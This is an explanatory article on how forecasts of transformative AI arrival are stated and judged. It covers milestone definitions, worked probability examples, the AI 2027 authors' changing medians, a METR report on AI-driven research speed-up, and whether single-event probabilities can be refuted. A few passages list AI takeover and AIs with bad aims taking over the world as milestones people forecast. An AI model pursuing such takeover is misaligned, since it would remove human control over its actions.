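# Communicating and evaluating probabilistic forecasts of transformative AI timelines

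## What does a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive say?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but governments, companies and researchers still have to plan around some guess about the date. Survey teams, prediction websites, think tanks, company executives and small research groups now publish forecasts. One such group, the AI Futures Project, released the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. People in the field use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level.

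A usable timeline needs a milestone, which is the event being forecast, and resolution criteria, which are the written test for whether and when it has happened. It also needs a probability distribution over dates, including some probability that the event never happens. The public tends to hear only a single year, which leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. It is often unclear whether that year is the most likely one or the one by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the two can be years apart.

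### Which event, and who decides that it has happened

The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats humans at most or all cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, defines AGI by economically valuable work and separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. A company could have an AI able to do a radiologist's whole job some years before any hospital lets it, and the effect on national output could take even longer. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz from November 2026, lists further events that people mean by "timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, visible takeover by AIs, and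 everyone's death. So two people who quote different years may be forecasting different events. The RAND review also finds wide disagreement among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say an Automated Coder (AC) exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group uses it as its working definition of AGI.

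These definitions are clear but awkward to test. No company has to make the choice that defines an Automated Coder, so an outsider would have to infer what it would choose. Broader milestones are even harder to test. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers one definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can ever build it. The sample is small, but these researchers answered the same question at about the same time and still disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan sensibly for being inside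 the cloud, and later agree that they are above it, without agreeing on the step at which they entered it.

The criteria can also change what a percentage refers to. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of forecasters, estimated what share of its members would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to AI progress by then. The average answer was 23%, which was easy to mistake for the experts' probability of rapid progress. An expert who felt sure of middling progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, could have given much the same answer. The Forecasting Research Institute later reworded its report to match the question, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

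### One distribution and its several dates

Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster describes the wait for some milestone, with agreed criteria, by a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and a sigma of 0.8 (both numbers are invented). "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the uncertainty is multiplicative. A wait of less than half the median is as likely as a wait of more than double, and here each has a chance of about 19%. Sigma sets the width of the distribution, and at 0.8 there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the wait falls between 1.8 and 8.9 years.

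The distribution is commonly drawn as a density curve or a cumulative curve. The density curve shows how concentrated the probability is around each date, and the area under it between two dates is the chance of arrival between them. The cumulative curve shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by each date, so it never falls. For this forecaster, the chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/4)/0.8), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. The end of 2027 is 2.75 years after April 2025, so the chance of arrival by then is Φ(ln(2.75/4)/0.8) ≈ Φ(−0.47), or about 32%.

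The same sum for other years gives about 2% for the rest of 2025, 13% for 2026, 17% for 2027, 15% for 2028, 12% for 2029 and 9% for 2030, which leaves about a third for everything later. The usual summary figures follow.

| Figure | Meaning | Wait in years | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | date with a 10% chance of arrival by then | 1.4 | late 2026 | 10% |
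| Mode | peak of the density curve | 2.1 | spring 2027 | 21% |
| Median | date with a 50% chance of arrival by then | 4.0 | early 2029 | 50% |
| Mean | average of all possible dates, weighted by probability | 5.5 | late 2030 | 66% |
| 90th percentile | date with a 90% chance of arrival by then | 11.2 | mid-2036 | 90% |

The mode, median and mean fall on different dates here because the distribution is skewed. In a symmetrical distribution they would coincide. The wait cannot be shorter than zero but could last decades, so the late end of the distribution (the right tail) stretches much further than the early end. The small chance of a very long wait pulls the mean out to 2030 but does not move the mode. The median falls between them because it depends only on how much probability lies on each side, regardless of how far away it is.

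This forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and also put the odds at about five to one against it, because 2027 is more likely than any other single year but much less likely than all the other years combined. Ordinary phrasing obscures this difference. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". That could mean that those two years were the peak of his probability distribution, or that they held more than half of the probability. A month later Amodei added that something similar would almost certainly come by 2030, which describes the tail of the distribution and is much more informative for a planner.

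A lognormal curve assigns all its probability to dates, so it gives none to the milestone never arriving. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of that has to multiply the curve's probabilities by 0.9. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 then falls from 32% to 29%, and the median moves from early 2029 to the autumn of that year. The mean becomes undefined, because "never" can't be averaged with dates.

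Published forecasts have much the same shape. Ord reproduces a forecast for TED-AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, made earlier in 2026 and has since replaced. It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Its median is 2038, and its 80% range is 3 to 100 years.

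### Forecasts, model outputs and other statements with dates in them

Some published distributions are direct model outputs that the forecasters themselves do not fully believe. A model's output follows from its equations and inputs, while an all-things-considered forecast also reflects the forecaster's judgment about whatever the model leaves out. The two can differ by years. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland explains that two versions of the group's April 2025 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, partly to allow for errors or omissions in the model. In January 2026 Lifland put the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the newer model did. Lifland put TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier than that model did, because it left out some ways in which AI would speed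 up its own development.

Forecasters have good reasons to make such adjustments. The newer model originally tied the Automated Coder to the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured in human working time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. Modelling choices alone can also change a forecast substantially. When the group rebuilt its model in late 2025, the improvements shifted its median for full coding automation by roughly 3 to 5 years (*AI Futures Model*, 2025).

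Readers who confuse these figures can think a forecaster has changed their mind when they haven't. The AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and several other papers compared its old modal year with the date its new model gives when every input is set to its median. The forecasts had moved later, but this comparison could not show by how much. In the running example, a newspaper that printed the mode one year and the median the next would report a delay of about two years even if the forecast had not changed.

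Other dated statements circulate as forecasts but aren't. A company target, for example, is a date to work towards. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian story based on the Guardian's, describes AI that can do AI research as a firm objective of the large companies. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Its managers could have set that date whether they thought they had a 30% or an 80% chance of meeting it.

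A warning draws attention to something bad enough to act on, so it can be worth giving even when the odds are quite low. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, on a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. "Reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%. The magazine adds that most people in AI safety still think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

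A scenario is a single connected story about how events might go. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", summarises the best-known one: AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. A planner can use a scenario without settling its probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts this way, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on the odds.

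### The same researchers, 69 years apart

Forecast dates can depend heavily on the choice of milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, the largest survey of its kind up to that time. One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines can do the same for every *occupation*. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 for tasks, compared with 10% in 2037 and 50% in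 2116 for occupations.

This gap is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. The gap also appeared in the first edition of the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the date by which researchers gave full automation even odds was 122 years away, far later than their date for tasks.

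Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest some possible explanations. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when they thought about occupations. Others may have answered about adoption, although the question told them to think about feasibility. This is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues also make it when they describe the occupations figure as requiring economic deployment.

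There is no strong reason to treat either date as the view of AI researchers. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the two questions and takes the median across respondents instead of averaging their probabilities. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It also finds that the tasks result has had far wider coverage than the occupations result, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date, even though the two questions are nearly the same.

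All these answers are three years old, and AI has moved quickly since. The same respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. The survey item asked for a solution without further human input, so on a strict reading, whether the proof counts depends on how much Alpöge contributed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts, expert forecasters and the general public had all underestimated progress.

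A newer edition of the survey has medians of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, still a gap of 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. That edition appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, and its authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies.

Forecasters who follow the AI companies closely now give much earlier dates, though for milestones they define themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) tentatively extrapolates that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz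 gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

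## What did the AI 2027 authors predict, and how have their forecasts moved since?

Five people wrote AI 2027: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen, who had worked in AI safety research; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the prose engaging. When they published it on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Both medians moved later over the next nine months, mostly because the authors corrected their model. During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, and by November both men thought an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027.

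### The story and the probabilities behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. In mid-2025, its customers can ask an AI agent to order a burrito, but the agents are unreliable and the better ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Later that year, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world. The authors included numbers so that people could check their claims. For instance, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 takes 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 did.

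The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The first ending they finished was a race between AI developers. Starting from roughly the same premises, they then wrote a more hopeful ending in which development slows down.

The introduction to AI 2027 calls the scenario the authors' "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as their goal. It also calls the scenario "one of many possible futures" and compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The authors thought some of the story's assumptions were unlikely. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the story's account of the goals its AIs develop, since any specific guess about an AI's goals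 is unlikely to be right.

The date in AI 2027 was also uncertain, and the introduction did not at first say whether 2027 was a mode or a median. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Alexander had given Kokotajlo's median on launch day in the Astral Codex Ten post introducing the scenario, but readers of only the scenario's opening page would have missed it.

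In *Timelines Forecast*, a technical supplement to AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting group FutureSearch to predict when the story's first big step, the superhuman coder, would arrive. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the later Automated Coder. Every forecast they made gave a "substantial chance" of a superhuman coder by 2027, and in that year specifically. They assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption to supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, so their dates should be earlier than those in a forecast of what will actually happen.

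The AI Futures Project later compiled a record of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians from their past statements. For April 2025, it quotes the launch post, in which Kokotajlo's median "for the intelligence explosion" had moved from 2027 to 2028. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI, so this forecast is close to an AGI forecast but not identical. A 2028 median means he thought an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 was less likely than not. Lifland's 2031 median came from adding a year to a 2030 median for the superhuman coder. The other three authors have no comparable record, though Alexander wrote in the launch post that the rest of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

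The scenario has an earlier date than any of these medians because the group began its first draft in January 2024, when lead author Kokotajlo's median was 2027. His median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI might do well on tests of research engineering some time before it could do the real job. By publication, 2027 was his mode but no longer his median.

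### Nine months of later dates

The table below shows the main revisions for the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and AGI, which the group equates with TED-AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | "around 2030" | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
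| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The group expects AC first, then SAR, then TED-AI, so the difference between the first and last rows doesn't measure how much it has changed its mind about AGI.

Lifland was the first to revise his forecast. In May 2025 he corrected the timelines model in response to feedback, which lengthened his forecasts "noticeably but not greatly", and by July his median forecast for AGI was 2033. He also cites "downlift", evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In November he wrote that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of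 uncertainty though".

The biggest change came from a new model, which the group describes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It starts with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and extends the trend to the length the modellers think an Automated Coder would need. They then adjust for three possibilities: growth in money, chips and staff may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and each doubling of task length may become easier than the last. They run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of dates.

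After the Automated Coder milestone, the model tracks research taste, AI researchers' term for skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone is reached when an AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

The new model forecast full coding automation in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. The authors attribute most of the delay to a change in how they modelled AI's contribution to AI research. They had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. They say that such modelling changes moved their views more than any new evidence did, so disappointing AI progress explains a smaller part of the delay.

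Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder, an AI that could do all of a company's coding, could not be more than five years away, but he thought this was probably wrong and mostly went with the model's forecast. Lifland's own forecast was again later than the model's, this time partly because training data might run short. In December 2025, he gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

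By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Kokotajlo's had moved by between two and three years since publication, and Lifland's by about four. Both had made much larger changes before. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and fell to 2050 the next year, after he "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests of language models. Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018, though that figure is a later guess based on the 30% chance he had given to human-level AI by 2040. Some of the other early forecasts also use related milestones, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, so the long-run record is only approximate.

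### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, and their forecast for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. METR had revised its measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast trend seen since 2024. The authors had previously estimated that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

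After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with an 80% success rate, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. If the doubling time holds steady at four months, this change brings the forecast forward by about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. That is a sizeable part of the revision, and it was based on one forecaster's impression of a single model. The authors also had other evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after release, and they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

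The August update changed the dates only slightly, but it relied less on task length. Lifland and colleagues added two ways to forecast the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They preferred the uplift method. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially until uplift reaches the level required for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

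The result of this calculation depends heavily on the doubling time. Uplift estimates from surveys of Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, or about 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower. With 3.5 months, the calculation gives November 2027.

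In August the authors also settled on forecasting the fastest technically feasible course of events. Until then they had not been clear about whether they were forecasting that or what would actually happen, and some had assumed one and some the other. This change could explain some of the difference between the August figures and earlier ones, although the authors do not estimate how much.

### The METR report and the return to 2027

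The sharpest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had let METR examine unreleased models' test scores, records of computing use and internal surveys, and interview about 15 staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

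METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not causing the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Progress was running at 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In AI 2027, AI does not speed up progress by this much until about five months later, so on this measure the real world was ahead of the scenario.

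The group's model had given this a low probability less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive of its August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. If METR is right, the model clearly underestimated the speed-up. In December 2025 the authors had lowered their estimate of the same quantity, AI's contribution to AI research, which pushed their dates back by years. METR's figures suggest that they lowered it too far.

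In the 10 November update, all six authors, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dean, expected the SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, so his forecast moved roughly three years earlier in three months.

They reached these dates by several routes:

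- A straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste gives July or September 2027 for the SAR, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027.
- Self-reported gains in staff productivity, extended exponentially, give mid-2028.
- The AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 after the authors discard every simulation that does not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026.

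The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they draw heavily on data from one company. The February 2027 result is also the weakest of the four. It comes from the few simulations in which a model that had just been badly wrong happened to match METR's estimate. In a typical simulation from this group, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the authors kept only the simulations that also showed a modest speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They published within five days of METR's report because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that there might be modelling errors and reached no firm conclusion about why the model had failed.

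### How far to trust the new evidence

Outsiders cannot check most of what persuaded METR. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

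The public figures also have weaknesses. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The mid-2028 date in the list above also relies on self-reports, which Lifland and colleagues concede may be too optimistic.

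The size of the surprise depends on where in METR's range the truth lies. If progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is a speed-up of only about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have seen the acceleration coming anyway. About six weeks before the report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If Mowshowitz is right, part of November's revision was a late response to evidence already public.

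Mother Jones raises the question of METR's independence. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it has since tightened its rules so that such an offer would now require recusal. The magazine also describes later OpenAI research, with richer public data, that found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The November update could not have included this research, which OpenAI published eight days later. The finding is a good reason to doubt that the whole industry has doubled its pace, but it weakens the forecast less, since the first SAR has to appear at only one company.

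## Does it mean anything to call a fast scenario one plausible outcome?

AI 2027's date has not passed, but its authors can already defend it against either result. If AGI arrives in 2027, they can take credit, and if it doesn't, they can truthfully say they called the scenario one of many possible futures. A critic would object that a claim its author can keep whatever happens is uninformative. That objection holds for "this could happen" but not for a probability stated in advance. Still, one miss is only weak evidence against a forecast of 30%, and critics are right to find that frustrating.

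The objection is also about fairness. A precise, frightening date brings press coverage and meetings with officials that a vague warning would not. When people doubt the date, the forecaster can retreat to the vague warning and keep the attention. Each revision also moves the date, so the forecaster may never have to admit a mistake. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, complains that American policy had come to depend on an idea with no sound analysis behind it, and reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, felt misled. Marcus wrote before the forecasters moved their dates earlier again in 2026, so "postponed" now looks premature, but his complaint applies whichever way the dates move.

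A related essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, calls Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case for AI catastrophe "functionally unfalsifiable". It criticizes their thesis about what AIs will try to do. AI 2027 is easier to test because it has a date.

### What a probability for a single event commits someone to

It is fair to ask what "30%" could mean for an event that happens at most once. We can check a claim that 40% of the balls in an urn are white by drawing enough of them, but we can't repeat 2027 to see how often the event occurs.

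One answer, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti, is that a probability is a degree of belief. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* adds that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability. On this view, a person's beliefs determine which bets they would accept. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of someone who assigns an event 50% and would bet on it at 1:1 odds or better. Similarly, someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 should be willing to buy a ticket that pays $100 if it does for up to $30, and to sell the same ticket for anything above $30.

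Beliefs that obey the axioms of probability are called coherent, and an opponent can exploit those that don't. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 but only a 25% chance by the end of 2028. An opponent sells her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2027, and buys a ticket from her for $25 that pays $100 if it arrives by the end of 2028. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the two payouts cancel and she loses $5. If it arrives in 2028, she owes $100 on the ticket she sold and loses $105 in total. If it arrives later, neither ticket pays and she again loses $5. A forecaster who names a probability for one year has therefore limited what she can consistently believe about the others.

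The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out that a fair price for a bet may measure the chance that the event happens *and* that somebody pays the winner. A person who expects AI to upend the economy might therefore offer very little for a ticket that pays out after AGI arrives, however likely she thinks AGI is. The two sides can avoid this problem with a loan. The doubter hands over $100 now, and the believer repays $120 at the start of 2028 if AGI has not arrived. Leaving interest aside, a believer who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by then expects to repay $84 on average, while a doubter who gives it 2% expects to get back $117.60. Both should want the deal, so their different probabilities must reflect a real disagreement.

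Coherence alone is a weak requirement. A person could coherently give AGI a 99% chance of arriving by next Tuesday. Calibration adds a check against the world, since events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Scott Alexander relies on this check in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, using the example of Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. Joe Biden's possible impeachment was a one-time event, like the arrival of AGI, but Samotsvety has answered many questions about such events, and those it puts at 17% happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader who cared about an impeachment would do better in the long run using the team's figure than a random one.

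This explains what a 30% forecast for AGI means, but gives little reason to trust any particular forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI has resolved yet, and that skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had failed.

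### Can anything refute it?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, and he saw in the 1930s that probability statements were a problem for this view. A forecast of 30% is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Even if a hundred separate events forecast at 30% all failed to happen, that would not logically contradict the forecasts. Popper proposed that scientists agree, as a rule of method, to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out.

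The rule is related to an older one called Cournot's principle, after the nineteenth-century mathematician. In the version that opens *Cournot’s principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024), an event with a probability close to 1 is nearly certain to occur in a single trial. So if a theory gives an event a tiny probability and the event happens, we have reason to doubt the theory.

Many philosophers reject the principle because improbable things happen constantly. Every lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning, yet one wins. In lecture slides, the statistician Glenn Shafer quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". Shafer defends a stricter version. His article on testing by betting treats a forecaster's probabilities as offers to bet. A critic stakes imaginary money against them and discredits the forecaster by multiplying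 the stake many times over. The critic must bet before seeing the outcome. This answers the lottery objection, because nobody can pick the winning ticket in advance except by luck.

The method shows how much each side risks over 2027. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of that year and a rival gives it 2%. The first forecaster can bet a dollar at the rival's odds and finish with $15 if AGI arrives in time (0.30/0.02) or about 71 cents if it doesn't (0.70/0.98). The rival can bet a dollar at the first forecaster's odds and finish with about 7 cents if AGI arrives in time (0.02/0.30) or $1.40 if it doesn't (0.98/0.70). AGI arriving in time would therefore count heavily against the rival, while its failure to arrive would count only slightly against the first forecaster.

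The critics have a point here, because a forecaster who gives one event a minority probability risks only a little. It takes about nine misses in a row, on separate questions at the same odds, to turn that $1.40 into $20. There is only one such question about AGI for each date, and the answers for neighbouring dates are closely linked, so the forecaster has to be tested mostly on other predictions.

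A full distribution can also be tested on the low probability it gives to late dates. The invented forecaster from earlier, with a median wait of four years from April 2025, leaves only about a 2% chance that the milestone comes after 2045. If it had not come by then, Cournot's principle would count heavily against that forecast. But this test takes twenty years, and it would take longer for a forecast with a longer tail. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, for example, left at least 10% for dates after 2050.

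### What "could", "plausible" and "40%" rule out

Forecasters' phrases for a fast scenario differ greatly in how much they rule out. The table applies four of them to the arrival of AGI by the end of 2027.

| Claim | What it excludes | Who would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "It could happen" | A probability of zero | Someone who thinks it impossible |
| "It is plausible" | Nothing definite, unless the speaker gives a threshold | Unclear |
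| "At least 10%" | Every figure below 10% | Someone at 2%, but not someone at 95% |
| "40%" | Every figure well away from 40% | Someone at 2%, and also someone at 90% |

Almost nobody disputes that the AI 2027 scenario could happen. Marcus calls it "conceivable" and allows a very small probability that the future goes exactly as described. Its authors could accept that too, since they thought some of the plot's details unlikely. Marcus and the authors disagree about whether AGI could arrive in 2027, regardless of the rest of the story. He wrote flatly that it would not, while they thought it might.

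"At least 10%" is a stronger claim than it sounds, because it contradicts everyone who thinks the chance is negligible. But it sets no upper limit, so someone nearly certain of AGI in 2027 can also say it sincerely. "40%" can be disputed as either too high or too low. Anyone who gives that figure also believes that AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2027, which a reader frightened by the scenario could easily miss.

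A dispute between 30% and 2% is large, because the odds are 3 to 7 and 1 to 49, a 21-fold difference. To move from 2% to 30%, a person would need evidence 21 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by that date as if it isn't. Two people who disagree this much must have quite different beliefs about how AI progress works.

Some sceptics have treated the AI 2027 forecast as definite enough to oppose. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Taylor Gordon Lunt calls its predictions "way off" and imagines gloating about it at Christmas 2027. Lunt then realised that the gloating would not count without a public prediction, and so wrote one.

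### The most likely year and the edge of the distribution

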